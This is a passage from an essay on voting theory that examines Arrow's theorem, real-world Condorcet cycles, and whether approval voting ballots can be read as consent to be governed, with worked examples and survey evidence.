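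Real elections occasionally produce cycles. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) analyses a race in which voters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick, Resnick to Manigo and Manigo to Hutchinson. In a Minneapolis council race in 2021, Arab beat Gordon, Gordon beat Worlobah and Worlobah beat Arab. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) points out that Worlobah won the instant-runoff count but had the fewest first and second places combined of the three. Kurrild-Klitgaard's *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (2001) found a cycle in a poll on whom Danes wanted as prime minister. In elections like these, Riker's description seems right, and the result depends heavily on the counting rule.

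Riker also claimed to find cycles in American history, for instance in the 1846 votes on the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery from land won from Mexico. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie argued that the evidence in these cases did not show cycles. The more recent figures support his view, at least for elections to office.

The figures are weaker evidence about policies, which matter here because Riker's populist wants the people's will to become law. Suppose that three equal groups vote on how to divide a budget of 100, and each wants as much as possible for itself. A division of 50, 50 and 0 loses to 60, 0 and 40, because the first and third groups gain. That loses to 0, 45 and 55, because the second and third groups gain. That in turn loses to the original division, because the first and second groups gain. Any division of the budget can start a cycle like this one, because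 two of the groups can always gain at the third's expense. So a people may well have a clear preference about who should be president but none about how to spend its taxes.

### A reply that does not depend on frequency

Ingham (*Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, 2018) thinks that how often cycles occur is beside the point. He considers the principle that an election result is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people, which he takes to require that the people prefer no other available result. He then imagines an election with well-informed voters, decent candidates and an honest count, in which majority preferences form a cycle. Whoever wins, a majority would rather have someone else, so by this principle every possible result is illegitimate. Ingham finds this absurd, since everyone has behaved as a democrat should.

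He argues that it is no defence to say that such an election is unlikely. Philosophers routinely test principles against unlikely cases, and this one requires only that more people hold opinions that some already hold. Demanding a larger majority before saying that the people prefer one candidate to another doesn't help either. If the threshold is three-quarters, four candidates are enough to cause the same problem. Suppose four groups of 25 voters rank them P, Q, R, S; Q, R, S, P; R, S, P, Q; and S, P, Q, R. Then P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats S and S beats P, each time by 75 to 25.

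Ingham's argument succeeds against a theory of legitimacy, but it does not show that the people lack a preference when there is no cycle, just as a person's occasional indecision does not show that they never want anything. The argument is also a problem for the view that legitimacy depends on the people's consent instead of their will. If 100 exemplary citizens each find only one candidate acceptable and split 34, 33 and 33, no candidate has the consent of most voters. If legitimacy required that consent, this election could not have a legitimate result either.

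Still, Ingham identifies a weakness in Mackie's case. Dowding, in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, similarly praises Mackie's attack on Riker's empirical claims but finds his theoretical case against Riker less convincing. A theoretical reply to Riker has to reject one of Arrow's conditions or question whether a popular will must come from rankings.

### Independence and strength of feeling

Many critics reject the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Barbaro and Kurella give an example in which 60 per cent of voters rank A, B, C and 40 per cent rank B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But under the Borda count, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, B wins by 240 points to 220 for every 100 voters. The minority ranks C between B and A, which may indicate that it prefers B to A more strongly than the majority prefers A to B. A defender of the Borda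 count can argue that the people's will should reflect this difference in strength, and that the independence condition rules out using the evidence for it.

Ingham defends independence as part of what "the will of the people" means. To say that the people prefer A to B is to report their attitudes to A and B, and it would be odd if the report changed because some of them had changed their minds about C. This seems right but incomplete, because how strongly someone prefers A to B is also an attitude to A and B. Arrow's conditions exclude strength of preference because his rules take in only rankings. Where a voter ranks C is poor evidence of that strength anyway, since the voter may see very little difference between all three candidates. In practice the dispute seldom changes the winner. Barbaro and Kurella found that 93.4 per cent of the Borda winners in their data were also Condorcet winners.

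One could ask voters how strongly they feel. Suppose the 51 voters who rank A, B, C value the candidates at 10, 9 and 0, and the 49 who rank them in reverse value C at 10, B at 9 and A at 0. The totals are 900 for B, 510 for A and 490 for C. If everyone valued B at 1 instead of 9, B's total would be 100 and A would win, even though the rankings would be the same. These totals always produce an ordering, and the order of A and B depends only on how voters value A and B.

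However, the numbers must mean the same thing for different people. If only the 51 used a scale from 0 to 100 and gave A 100 and B 90, A would beat B by 5,100 to 5,031. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if we know how strongly each person feels but cannot compare one person's feelings with another's. If we can make such comparisons, it no longer follows. One could make the scales comparable by giving everyone's favourite 10 and least favourite 0, but then the result between A and B would again depend on the other candidates. If C withdrew, the 51 would have to give B 0 and the 49 would have to give B 10, and A would beat B by 510 to 490.

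Some utilitarians think the theorem is irrelevant. They say that the good of society is the total welfare of its members, and that a voting method is good to the extent that it elects candidates with high totals, whichever of Arrow's conditions it breaks. They test methods by simulating voters with known levels of welfare and checking who wins. This is a coherent way to judge results, but it requires neither a will of the people nor their consent, and it doesn't show that such a will exists. Electing B could produce the higher total even when most people, after careful thought, want A.

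### Votes as evidence

The philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn, in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), questioned whether votes have to express preferences. A voter may instead be giving an opinion about what would serve the common good, and that opinion can be right or wrong. The election result is then evidence about the common good, which doesn't depend on the election, and the useful question is how reliable that evidence is. On this view a cycle, like conflicting testimony from witnesses, makes the truth harder to find but doesn't show that there is none.

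Ingham replies that majority judgements about the common good can form a cycle, just as majority preferences can. This is a problem for anyone who defines the people's will as whatever most of them judge to be best. Someone who thinks the common good is a fact independent of anyone's vote avoids the problem, but is then no longer describing what the people want.

Coleman and Ferejohn also argued that Riker could not attack populism in this way and keep his own liberal view of elections. If election results are meaningless, so is voting an official out, and the threat of removal gives officials little reason to behave well. The same argument applies to people who use Arrow's theorem to replace the will of the people with the consent of the governed. They also need election results to mean something, so they must explain why approval voting escapes the problem.

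### How approval voting escapes

Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, gave the most precise account of how approval voting escapes the theorem. They assumed that voters have two-class preferences, so each voter sorts the candidates into a better and a worse group and is indifferent within each group. They then treated approval voting as a rule that produces a complete social ordering by ranking candidates by their number of approvals.

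With such voters, counting marks and comparing candidates by majority vote give the same result. Suppose that 40 voters mark both X and Y, 25 mark only X, 20 mark only Y and 15 mark neither. X beats Y by 65 marks to 60. In a two-way contest, 25 voters prefer X, 20 prefer Y and the rest are indifferent. The margin is five both times, because a voter who marks both adds one to each total. Majority preferences therefore follow the order of the totals, so they cannot form a cycle. The economist Ken-Ichi Inada noticed this in 1964.

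Maniquet and Mongin went further and proved that, with three or more candidates, approval voting is the only rule for two-class preferences that satisfies four conditions:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Anonymity, which means that exchanging two voters' preferences changes nothing.
- Weak Pareto, also as in Arrow's theorem.
- Pareto indifference, which means that if every voter is indifferent between two candidates, society is too.

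Without anonymity, the rule could simply follow one voter's preferences. Without Pareto indifference, it could give some candidates a head start of a few votes. Without independence, it could give each voter one vote to divide equally among the candidates he or she marks. Marking Z would then weaken that voter's support for X.

The proof first shows that independence and Pareto indifference together force the rule to treat all candidates alike. Anonymity then means that only the number of voters on each side can matter. If as many voters prefer X to Y as prefer Y to X, swapping the two groups shows that the candidates must tie. Maniquet and Mongin show that, under their conditions, any extra support breaks a tie, so the candidate with more marks ranks higher.

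The result meets all of Arrow's conditions except that the rule should work for every possible set of preferences. But it does not obviously help the argument from consent. If voters have two-class preferences, there is a coherent social ordering that majorities also prefer, and one could call it the will of the people. Horn (2024), in *Three Unique Virtues of Approval Voting*, comes close to this and recommends approval voting as a way to realize "majoritarian democratic will". An advocate who uses Arrow to deny that the people have a will, and this theorem to defend approval voting, has to explain why an ordering that satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions is not the people's will.

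### Declaring candidates acceptable

Someone who cares about consent may want more than an ordering of the candidates. Voters' preferences divide the candidates into acceptable and unacceptable, and it would be natural for society's verdict to do the same.

The obvious method puts the candidates with the most marks in the upper class and the rest in the lower class. Maniquet and Mongin use a two-voter example to show how this goes wrong.

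| | Voter 1 marks | Voter 2 marks | Marks for X, Y, Z | Society's upper class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First election | X | Z | 1, 0, 1 | X and Z |
| Second election | X and Z | Z | 1, 0, 2 | Z |

Society ranks X above Y in the first election, but in the second they are tied in the lower class. Yet in both elections voter 1 prefers X to Y and voter 2 is indifferent between them. The only change is that voter 1 also marks Z in the second election, so the method violates independence.

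Maniquet and Mongin then proved that if voters and society both sort candidates into at most two classes, any rule that satisfies independence and weak Pareto makes one voter a dictator.

The proof uses decisive groups, whose members get their way on any two candidates whenever they all agree. Society's ranking has only two classes, so if X is above Y, no candidate can be above X or below Y. Maniquet and Mongin use this to show that a group is decisive if it gets its way even once on two candidates when nobody outside it agrees.

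Suppose the smallest decisive group has more than one member, and split it into two parts. The first part marks only X, the second marks X and Z, and everyone outside the group marks only Y. The whole group prefers X to Y, so society ranks X above Y. Society cannot rank Z above Y, because only the second part prefers Z to Y, and it would then be decisive alone, though it is smaller than the smallest decisive group. So society ranks Y at least as high as Z, and therefore X above Z. But only the first part prefers X to Z, so it would be decisive alone, which is impossible for the same reason. The smallest decisive group must therefore have one member, who is the dictator.

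The force of this result against an official list of acceptable candidates depends on a detail that Maniquet and Mongin point out themselves. Their proof treats a voter who approves of both X and Y exactly like one who rejects both, since each is indifferent between the two. An approval ballot records the difference. Suppose three people vote and society declares a candidate acceptable if at least two of them mark the name. Voter 1 marks X and not Y. If the other two mark both, X and Y both pass. If one of them instead marks neither, X passes with two marks and Y fails with one. Nobody's preference between X and Y has changed, so the method breaks independence as Arrow defined it. But each candidate's result depends only on that candidate's marks, which is all the independence one could reasonably want here.

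A society can therefore declare candidates acceptable without a dictator if it fixes a number of marks that they must reach. It must treat a mark as a judgement about one candidate, not just as part of a comparison, and accept that sometimes several candidates will pass and sometimes none. Simple approval voting only chooses a winner, and Maniquet and Mongin note that their theorem about dictators has no counterpart for such rules, because choosing B does not imply that society is indifferent among the other candidates.

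### When a candidate withdraws

Real voters often sort candidates into more than two levels of preference, as everyone does in the electorate of 51 and 49. If each voter uses a fixed rule to decide from their ranking how many names to mark, approval voting turns rankings into a social ordering, and Arrow's theorem applies to it again.

Under the recipe "mark your top two", B has 100 marks and A has 51. If A's 51 supporters move C above B, so that they rank A, C, B, they mark A and C instead, and B falls to 49 marks. A is now ahead of B, although no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Approval voting avoids this only because its rule does not fix how far down their rankings voters mark.

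If voters are free to decide which names to mark, a candidate's withdrawal can change the winner. Suppose that everyone in the original electorate has marked two names, and then C withdraws. If officials cross out C's name and recount the same ballots, B still beats A by 100 to 51. But if the voters get new ballots, anyone who marks both remaining names has no effect on the result. A's 51 supporters therefore have good reason to mark only A, and C's 49 former supporters to mark only B. If they do, A wins by 51 to 49.

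Approval voting therefore satisfies independence if voters' ballots stay fixed, but not if only their preferences do. In this example it is less stable than the rules it would replace, since choose-one voting and instant-runoff voting both elect A whether or not C runs.

Arrow's condition concerns changes in voters' opinions about a fixed list of candidates, and Horn thinks that approval voting satisfies a suitable version of it as long as voters mark all and only the candidates they approve of. He accepts that voters may reasonably change where they draw the line between approval and disapproval when the list changes. In his example, a hostile power has seized a parent and two children. It offers to kill both children, kill one, or send the family home to lasting poverty, and the parent approves only of the last. If the captors add an offer to send the family home rich, the parent may reasonably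 approve only of that.

This is a good defence of the voters, since it is not irrational to mark different names when the choices change. It is less help to anyone who takes a mark as consent to be governed. When C withdraws, B loses the marks of 51 people who think as well of B as before. If their marks recorded consent, they have withdrawn it because somebody else left the race. If they had kept marking everyone they found acceptable, B would have beaten A by 100 to 51 in a two-way contest, even though 51 of the 100 voters preferred A.

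## What a mark of approval means

Once C withdraws, A's 51 supporters have good reason to stop marking B. This makes sense if their marks meant only that they preferred B to C. But Premise 3 requires a mark to mean that the voter consents to being governed by the candidate. Whether it does depends on how voters use their marks, and the usual instruction, to mark any number of names, leaves that to them.

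### Three readings of a mark

On an absolute reading, a mark means that the voter thinks the candidate is good enough for the office, whoever else is running. Premise 3 requires at least this much. On a relative reading, a mark means that the voter would rather have this candidate than the result she otherwise expects. On a bare reading, a mark only adds one to a candidate's total, and voters may make it out of admiration, fear, party loyalty or habit.

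Suppose a voter privately scores four candidates from 0 to 100 and considers anyone below 50 unfit for office. She has seen no polls, so she treats all four as equally likely to win and expects the winner's score to be the average of the four.

| Field | Her scores | Her marks on the absolute reading | Her marks on the relative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90, 80, 70, 60 | All four | The top two, who beat the average of 75 |
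| Weak | 40, 30, 20, 10 | Nobody | The top two, who beat the average of 25 |
| Mixed | 90, 80, 20, 10 | The top two | The top two, who beat the average of 50 |

On the bare reading, the voter could mark any combination of names in any of the three fields, and others could infer from her marks only which candidates she chose to help.

If she uses marks in the absolute way, her ballot has no effect in either the strong field or the weak one, even though she has clear preferences in both. Brams and Fishburn proved in 1978 that a voter who is not indifferent among all the candidates should mark every candidate she likes best and none whom she likes least. Any other ballot can be replaced by one that never serves her worse and sometimes serves her better. If she uses marks in the relative way, she keeps her influence, but premise 3 is false of her, because she marks two candidates she thinks unfit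 in the weak field and leaves blank two she would gladly accept in the strong field.

Some advocates combine the readings. Michael Ossipoff, who has written in favour of approval voting for the website Democracy Chronicles, advises people to mark all the acceptable candidates, and only those, if an unacceptable one could win. Otherwise, he advises them to mark every candidate who is better than the result they expect, asking whether they would rather appoint that person than hold the vote. A mark therefore means "acceptable" in the first case and "better than I expect" in the second. Interfluidity's 2024 blog essay *How to understand approval voting* treats the first mark on a ballot as the voter's own choice and any further marks as "an act of generosity" towards candidates the voter can live with, though all the marks count equally.

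The choice of reading greatly affects how much support a winner seems to have. Brams and Fishburn reported two estimates by D. R. Kiewiet of how approval voting would have worked in the 1968 US presidential election between Richard Nixon, Hubert Humphrey and George Wallace. Both used a survey in which people rated how warmly they felt towards each candidate on a 100-degree scale. For one estimate, Kiewiet assigned marks according to people's reported votes and how warmly they felt, which is close to the absolute reading. For the other, he assumed that everyone knew Wallace could not win and used their marks to choose between Nixon and Humphrey. Wallace's supporters therefore also marked whichever of the two they rated higher, however low the rating.

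| Candidate | Actual vote | Marks by warmth | Marks that separate the front-runners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon | 43.4% | 69.8% | 53.4% |
| Humphrey | 42.7% | 60.8% | 46.6% |
| Wallace | 13.5% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

Nixon wins under both estimates, and Brams and Fishburn thought the true figures would have fallen between them. But his support differs by 16 points between the two, even though voters' feelings are the same in both. Brams and Fishburn also argued that voters would see results as more legitimate if a majority had marked the winner. In the last column, everyone marks exactly one of the two front-runners, so one of them must get a majority unless they tie, and that majority shows no more consent than a majority in any two-way race.

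### Voters who see only two classes of candidate

The absolute and relative readings agree in the mixed field because the voter sees a wide gap between two good candidates and two bad ones. The extreme case is two-class preferences, where the voter is indifferent within each group. A voter with these preferences has one best ballot, however others vote. Brams and Fishburn's proof covers this as a special case.

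1. Take any ballot the voter might cast, and hold everyone else's ballots fixed.
2. If it leaves out a candidate from the better group, add that mark. Only that candidate's total rises, so either the result stays the same or that candidate wins or joins a tie. The voter likes nobody more, so she cannot lose by this.
3. If it includes a candidate from the worse group, remove that mark. Only that candidate's total falls, so the result can change only to that candidate's disadvantage. The voter likes nobody less, so again she cannot lose.
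4. Repeating these steps turns any ballot into one that marks the whole better group and nobody else, and at no step does she do worse.
5. Each change can also matter. If a candidate from each group are level and far ahead of the rest, one mark decides the election.

The voter therefore needs no polls and no theory about how others will vote, and approval voting is strategy-proof for her. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently that, with three or more candidates, no reasonable rule is strategy-proof for every possible set of rankings unless one voter dictates the result. Approval voting is strategy-proof here only because the voters have such simple preferences. Brams and Fishburn also proved that, among rules without rankings that specify how many names people may mark (such as exactly two, or either one or three), only approval voting gives every two-class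 voter a single best ballot.

Since honest ballots are also the best ballots, the totals reflect what voters prefer. Inada noticed that when each voter sorts the candidates into only two classes, a candidate with more marks than another would also beat that candidate in a two-way contest. The candidate with the most marks therefore beats or ties every other candidate one on one.

Choose-one voting gives no such guarantee, as a version of Brams and Fishburn's example shows. Of 101 voters, one likes only X, 50 like only Y, and 50 like X and Z equally. With approval ballots, X wins with 51 marks to 50 each for Y and Z. With choose-one ballots, the 50 who like both X and Z must pick one of them. If 48 pick X and two pick Z, Y wins 50 to 49, although 51 of the 101 voters prefer X to Y.

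These results support the argument from consent less than they seem to. If 100 voters each accept only one candidate and split 34, 33 and 33, the candidate with 34 marks beats each rival by 34 to 33. That candidate passes the majority test, although 66 of the 100 voters put the winner in their worse group.

The better group also doesn't have to be acceptable to the voter. A voter may think three candidates equally unfit and the fourth dangerous. These are two-class preferences, so the five steps show that the voter's best ballot marks the three unfit candidates. The proof establishes that the marks honestly show which group each candidate belongs to. They also show which candidates the voter finds acceptable only if we assume separately that the voter's two groups are the fit and the unfit.

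### Deriving the rule from principles

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two candidates, majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, and lets one extra supporter break a tie. Approval voting is equivalent to majority rule when there are two candidates, because marking both doesn't affect who wins.

*Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences* (Vorsatz 2007) extended May's result to any number of candidates. If voters have two-class preferences, approval voting is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats candidates alike, is strategy-proof, and is strictly monotone. Strictly monotone means roughly that a winning or tied candidate who gains a supporter then wins outright. May did not need to require strategy-proofness, because with two candidates nobody gains by misreporting their preference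 if added support never hurts a candidate.

Brandl and Peters (2022), in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, found eight sets of conditions that only approval voting satisfies. All eight include consistency, which requires that if two separate groups of voters hold their own elections and share at least one winner, the combined group must elect exactly the shared winners. Their basic theorem adds two more conditions.

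- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the winners are exactly the candidates that voter marks.
- Disjoint equality: if there are two voters and they mark no candidate in common, everyone whom either of them marks ties for first place.

Disjoint equality rules out making a mark worth less when a voter marks more names. Endriss and Fioravanti (2024) mention in *Voting with Partial Orders* that theorists have also studied such rules. If each voter has one vote, split equally among the names marked, and one voter marks A while another marks B and C, then A wins outright with one vote to half a vote each for B and C.

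The proof works by adding voters. Suppose that a rule meets all three conditions, that X has the most marks, and that the rule elects Y but not X. Each existing voter who marks only one of X and Y gets a new partner who marks just the other, and each voter who marks neither gets a partner who marks both. The two voters in each pair have no marks in common, so disjoint equality puts X and Y among the pair's winners. Voters who mark both need no partner, since faithfulness already makes X and Y winners for each of them. Consistency then requires the enlarged electorate to elect both X and Y.

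Since X had at least as many marks as Y, at least as many new voters mark only Y as mark only X. We can pair each new voter who marks only X with one who marks only Y. X and Y tie in each pair, any voter left over elects Y alone, and those who mark both elect both, so Y is a winner among the new voters. Y also won among the original voters. By consistency, the enlarged electorate can elect only candidates who won in both groups. X did not win in the original group, so the enlarged electorate cannot elect X, which contradicts the earlier result that it does. A similar argument shows that nobody with fewer marks than X can win.

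Brandl and Peters show that other conditions can replace disjoint equality, provided that the rule treats voters alike and candidates alike. One is strategy-proofness. Another is that if a clone of a candidate enters the race, marked by exactly the same voters, it must win or lose with the original and leave everyone else's result unchanged. This condition addresses the problem of two similar candidates splitting a majority, which led several inventors to approval voting. A third is that removing a loser must not change the winners. Approval voting can fail this test in the electorate of 51 and 49, but those voters do not have two-class preferences.

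Maniquet and Mongin derived approval voting from a version of Arrow's conditions. Like Vorsatz, and Brandl and Peters, they assume that voters sort candidates into two groups. A critic can reply that this assumption builds in the approval ballot from the start. Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, answer this objection by assuming nothing about ballots. In their model a ballot may be a mark, a ranking, a set of grades or any other signal, and approval voting is the only rule that meets their five conditions.

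| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Two groups with winners in common elect exactly those winners when they vote together. | Electing whoever wins or ties every two-way contest |
| Unbiasedness | Whatever result some voters can produce for one candidate, other voters could produce for another. | Giving one candidate a head start |
| No single voter overrides | Adding one voter never removes all the previous winners. | Borda's points, or adding up grades |
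| Opposite opinions | Whatever ballot one voter casts, another can cast one that cancels it and leaves every candidate tied. | Choose-one voting without abstention |
| Refinement | A voter who can support a group of candidates can also support any smaller group within it. | Always declaring a tie among everyone |

The condition on single voters rules out Borda's points, which satisfy the other four conditions. Suppose one voter ranks X, Y, Z, so that X wins with three points to Y's two and Z's one. If a second voter ranks Y, Z, X, then Y wins with five points to X's four and Z's three, so one added voter has removed the only winner. With approval ballots, one extra voter can at most close a gap of one mark and create a tie. Ceron and Gonzalez prove that consistency, unbiasedness and this condition together imply that every ballot counts only as a list of supported candidates, even if the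 voter wrote more on it.

The theorem supports premise 4, that the omitted ranking is not needed, because it derives the two-class ballot instead of assuming it. But its condition on single voters is hard to justify except by saying that nobody's opinion should count for more than one step, and someone who cares about strength of feeling will deny that. The theorem does not support premise 3, because it gives a reason to count support without settling what counts as supporting someone. Ceron and Gonzalez point out that officials could collect grades from 0 to 10 and treat anything above 6 as support. They could even read the same ballot differently for different voters, and the rule would still count as approval voting.

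### How many voters see two classes

The programmer Bram Cohen, in *Approval Voting Is A Bad Idea*, objects that voters who can only approve or disapprove may still have more than two levels of preference. Brams and Fishburn expected that with few candidates many voters would have only two or three levels, but had no data on this. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *Dichotomous Preferences*, say that no earlier study had tested the assumption systematically.

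They used three surveys in which people both rated candidates or parties and marked those they approved of. Two covered the French presidential elections of 2017 (in Grenoble) and 2022 (online), and the third covered the 2019 regional election in Graz, Austria. They looked for people whose ratings differed less within the marked and unmarked groups than between them. They thought exact two-class preferences were too rare to look for, since hardly anyone gives eleven candidates only two different ratings.

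| | Grenoble 2017 | Graz 2019 | France 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,069 | 937 | 1,365 |
| Options | 11 candidates | 6 parties | 12 candidates |
| Never rated an unmarked option above a marked one | 90.2% | 86.0% | 81.3% |
| Roughly two-class, by their main measure | 68.4% | 50.8% | 55.2% |
| Roughly two-class, by the most generous measure | 84.5% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Roughly two-class, by the strictest measure | 49% | 6% | 35% |

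Most people mark the candidates they rate highest, which favours approval voting but isn't evidence that they sort candidates into two classes. Someone who rates six candidates at evenly spaced points and marks only the top one also fits this pattern. The other figures depend heavily on the measure, ranging from 6 to 76 per cent in Graz.

Barbaro and Kurella also used a computer to find how many clusters best described each person's ratings, without using the marks. Two clusters were clearly best for between 50 and 65 per cent of people. Because this method needs only ratings, they could apply it to surveys of 212,729 people after 172 elections in 54 countries. The results from the three smaller surveys fell within the range found in this larger set. They conclude that two classes are an acceptable approximation, better than three or four, but that the description does not fit about 30 to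 40 per cent of respondents.

The guarantee of a single best ballot no longer holds when a voter's preferences only roughly fit two classes. A voter who scores the candidates 90, 85, 20 and 10 has two classes for most purposes, but if the contest is between her top two, she does better to leave the second one blank. Richard Niemi showed in 1984 that approval voting loses several of its attractive properties even when preferences depart only slightly from two classes. Brams and colleagues replied in 1988 that much of the case for approval voting does not assume two classes. They are right, but the results that do not assume it are weaker.

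### Does "approve" mean the same to everyone?

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki think that voting theory went wrong by asking voters to compare candidates at all. In *Judge: Don't Vote!*, they complain, much as Brams and Sanver do, that a ranking does not show how highly the voter thinks of each candidate. In an experiment alongside the 2007 French presidential election, a third of voters had no single favourite. Balinski and Laraki want voters to grade each candidate in words that everyone understands the same way.

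A mark on an approval ballot is a judgement about one candidate, but Balinski and Laraki (2020) argue in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* that two grades are too few. They report experiments showing that "approve" is not the opposite of "disapprove". If so, a blank may mean something milder than refusal, and a winner with marks from 55 of 100 voters doesn't necessarily have 45 people against him.

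A review of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* (2022) gives an example in their spirit, with five voters and two candidates.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Good | Good |
| B | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good | Very good |

A wins by five marks to four if "approve" means "at least acceptable", but B wins by three to two if it means "at least good". The voters' opinions are the same in both cases, so the reviewer concludes that approval voting gives arbitrary results.

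Brams and his colleagues had already answered a similar charge from Donald Saari and Jill Van Newenhizen, who argued in 1988 that results depend too much on where voters happen to draw the line. They replied that where a voter draws the line is itself information. In a three-candidate race, a voter who marks only the favourite cares most about electing that person, and one who marks two cares most about keeping the third out. On this view, voters who draw the line in different places are expressing different opinions, and officials should not try to make them draw it in the same place.

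An advocate of consent can better answer that consent does not require a shared standard. Two patients can both validly consent to the same operation even if one would accept far greater risks than the other, as long as each signature expresses agreement to the operation. Likewise, one voter may consent to anybody "acceptable" and another only to somebody "good", as long as both use their marks to consent.

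Barbaro and Kurella's surveys give some evidence of what people mean by a mark. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical line between marked and unmarked options fell at about 65 in all three surveys, though many people drew it anywhere from 40 to 80. The Grenoble ballot labelled the middle of the scale "indifferent", so people there were mostly marking candidates they favoured and leaving blank some they would merely have tolerated. The similarity across three different sets of candidates fits the absolute reading slightly better than the relative one. But respondents were not filling a real office, so they had no reason to withhold a second mark to help a favourite.

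In a real election they would have one. The five-voter example has only two candidates, so a voter who prefers one does best to mark only that one. Voter 1 marks A, voters 3 and 5 mark B, and the other two have no net effect. B, the majority's choice, wins by two to one, and the result no longer depends on what "approve" means. But voter 3, who thinks A acceptable, and voter 5, who thinks A good, have both left A blank. The guarantee that the winner is a Condorcet winner depends on voters marking whichever group they like better, while premise 3 depends on their marking everyone who is good enough.

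The wording on the ballot could encourage voters to mark the candidates they consent to be governed by. Ceron and Gonzalez cite experiments in which the labels on a ballot affected how people voted. In a 1976 study that Brams and Fishburn describe, John Kellett and Kenneth Mott asked 225 Pennsylvanians to mark any presidential contenders "whose nomination you can support", and 72 per cent of those voting marked two, three or four. A ballot could ask voters outright which candidates they would consent to be governed by. But a voter who scores her four candidates 90, 80, 70 and 60 would then have to mark all of them to answer truthfully, and her ballot would not help her favourite.

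## Where voters draw the line

A voter with two-class preferences has one best approval ballot, no matter how other people vote. A voter who likes some acceptable candidates better than others has to choose among several ballots. Her marks record consent, as premise 3 requires, only if she bases that choice on consent.

### Sincere and undominated ballots

A ballot is sincere if, for every candidate the voter approves, she also approves everyone she likes better. A voter who ranks A, B, C can sincerely approve A alone, A and B, or all three. If she ranks ten candidates without ties, she has ten sincere ballots, all consistent with her ranking.

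A ballot is undominated if no other ballot would serve the voter at least as well in every situation and better in some. An undominated approval ballot always includes the voter's favourite candidate and never her least favourite. A voter who ranks three candidates A, B, C therefore has two undominated ballots, A alone or A and B. Both are sincere, so she only has to decide whether to mark B.

With four candidates, it can occasionally help a voter to leave a gap, meaning to approve one candidate but not another she prefers. Weber describes a voter who expects any close race to be either between her first and second choices or between her third and fourth, and thinks the two are equally likely. She should mark her first and third choices, because a mark for her second could only hurt her first, while a mark for her third could only keep out her fourth. These beliefs are odd because they make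 the second choice a serious rival to the first but never to the fourth. Weber shows that gaps never help under a more natural assumption: if one candidate is twice as likely as another to be in a close race with a third, the same ratio holds for a close race with anybody else.

In *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, Endriss asked whether leaving a gap could help a voter who already knows everyone else's ballot. With three candidates it never does, but with four it can. In his example, a voter ranks the candidates P, Q, R, S, and the other voters have given Q and S ten marks each and P and R nine each. If she marks only P, then P, Q and S tie. If she marks P and Q, Q wins. If she marks P and R, skipping Q, all four tie.

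Even here, the gap cannot help a voter who judges a tie by the average value of the tied candidates, if a fair lottery breaks ties. She would prefer the four-way tie to a win for Q only if she valued Q below the average of all four candidates, and she would prefer it to the three-way tie only if she valued R above that average. Both cannot be true, because she likes Q better than R. In practice, the strategic question under approval voting is how far down her ranking a voter should go in approving candidates.

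### When a second mark pays

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, supply the standard answer. A mark for candidate *j* matters only if one vote decides between *j* and some rival *k*. Write *p_jk* for the chance of that, and *u_j* for how much the voter values a win for *j*. If her mark replaces *k* with *j*, she gains *u_j − u_k*, which is negative if she likes *k* better. Adding up over all the rivals gives her expected gain:

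gain from marking *j* = sum over every rival *k* of *p_jk* × (*u_j − u_k*)

She should mark *j* if the sum is positive and leave *j* unmarked if it is negative. She can decide on each candidate separately. If she marks both *j* and *k*, the term *p_jk* × (*u_j − u_k*) in the sum for *j* cancels the same term with the opposite sign in the sum for *k*, which is correct because marking both has no effect on a race between them. The rule ignores three-way ties, which are much rarer than two-way ties in a large electorate.

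Suppose a voter values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0.

| Expected close races | Gain from marking A | Gain from marking B | Gain from marking C | Best ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally likely (1/3 each) | 4.7 | 0.7 | −5.3 | A and B |
| A against B 0.8, the other pairs 0.1 each | 4.2 | −2.6 | −1.6 | A |
| B against C 0.8, the other pairs 0.1 each | 1.4 | 4.4 | −5.8 | A and B |

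For example, when A against B has a chance of 0.8, the gain from marking B is 0.8 × (6 − 10) + 0.1 × (6 − 0) = −2.6, so the voter does better to leave B unmarked. Her opinion of B is the same in every row. When all the pairs are equally likely, the rule is to mark every candidate she rates above the average of the field, which here is 5.3.

Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, express the choice as a threshold. They score each voter's favourite at 1 and least-liked candidate at 0. On this scale, B is worth 0.6 to this voter. Setting three-way ties aside, she should mark B if 0.6 is more than *p_AB* / (*p_AB* + *p_BC*). That threshold is 0.5 when the pairs are equally likely and 0.89 when A against B is the most likely close race.

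The rule uses only differences between values, so it fits the relative reading of a mark rather than the absolute one. A voter who scores the candidates 100, 96 and 90 should cast the same ballot as one who scores them 10, 6 and 0 if both expect the same close races.

The 2000 presidential election shows why a voter might mark a candidate he does not approve of. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, while 97,421 people there voted for Ralph Nader. Under approval voting, a Nader supporter who preferred Al Gore to Bush would have had good reason to mark Gore as well, even if he thought Gore unfit to be president.

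### The leader rule

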